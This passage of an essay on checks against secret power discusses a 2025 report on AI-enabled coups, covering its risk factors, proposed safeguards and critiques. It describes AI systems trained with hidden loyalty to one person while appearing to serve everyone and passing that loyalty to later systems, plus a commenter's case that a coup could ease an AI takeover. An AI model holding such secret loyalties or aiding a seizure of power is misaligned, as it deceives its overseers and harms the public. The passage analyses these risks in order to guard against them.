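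The reforms of the 1970s probably did some good. A group that reviewed the NSA's work for President Obama found no evidence that the agency had illegally targeted domestic political activity, which the FBI had done in King's time. But the overseers neither stopped nor disclosed a programme that had achieved little, and the public learned of it only because a contractor broke the law. A system built to catch every possible mass murderer would collect far more information, and officials would have a better excuse for keeping it secret, because the details could help an attacker.

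### Could AI replace a ruler's accomplices?

Checks on secret power have also depended on people inside the government who refuse orders or disclose them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev and, according to Bostrom, at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

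In *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials whose co-operation rulers have always needed. They identify three risk factors:

- Singular loyalty. A head of state or company chief could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person and carry out orders that people would refuse.
- Secret loyalty. Someone could train AI systems to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. Those systems could then build the same loyalty into later ones, including military systems.
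- Exclusive access. A few people could keep the best AI for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design to themselves.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for both companies and governments. They say developers should train their models to refuse to help with a coup, let independent experts check the models for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several parties. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no individual should command enough of it to seize power. They would also avoid a single national AI project unless it were needed to reduce other risks. Bostrom, by contrast, says that one dominant superpower could in theory supply the global governance he describes.

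Nobody has staged a coup in this way, so the argument relies on earlier coups and on what AI can already do. The safeguards also have weaknesses. The AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) considers the downsides of making AI loyal to the law. An obvious one is that a leader who controls the legislature can change the law first, as Hitler did in 1933.

A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* warns that a government could use these safeguards as a pretext to put its allies in charge of supervising AI laboratories. The fear is reasonable, because in June 2026 the US government forced a company it was feuding with to withdraw two models. Preventing the president from appointing or dismissing supervisors unilaterally would reduce the danger.

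Another commenter in the same discussion thinks a coup would make it easier for AI systems to seize power. Most people would oppose the coup, so the plotters could not rely on them to help supervise the AI and would have to trust it. Checking AI systems for secret loyalties should reduce the risk of both a coup and an AI takeover. Sharing powerful AI more widely makes a coup harder, but it also means more people could lose control of a system.

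AI can make a coup easier without replacing a whole army. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that Anthropic's Mythos model, which is skilled at hacking, already reduces the number of people needed for targeted disruption. If each member of a plot independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, a plot of 50 people has about an 8% chance of staying secret, while a plot of five has about a 77% chance.

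Before releasing a model of this class more widely, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* calls this a useful precedent because it strengthened important defenders first. It also temporarily gave a small group exclusive access to an unusually capable hacking tool, which is close to the third risk factor. Outsiders can judge such an arrangement only if they know who has the model and what those users may do with it, but the American framework for early government access is still secret.
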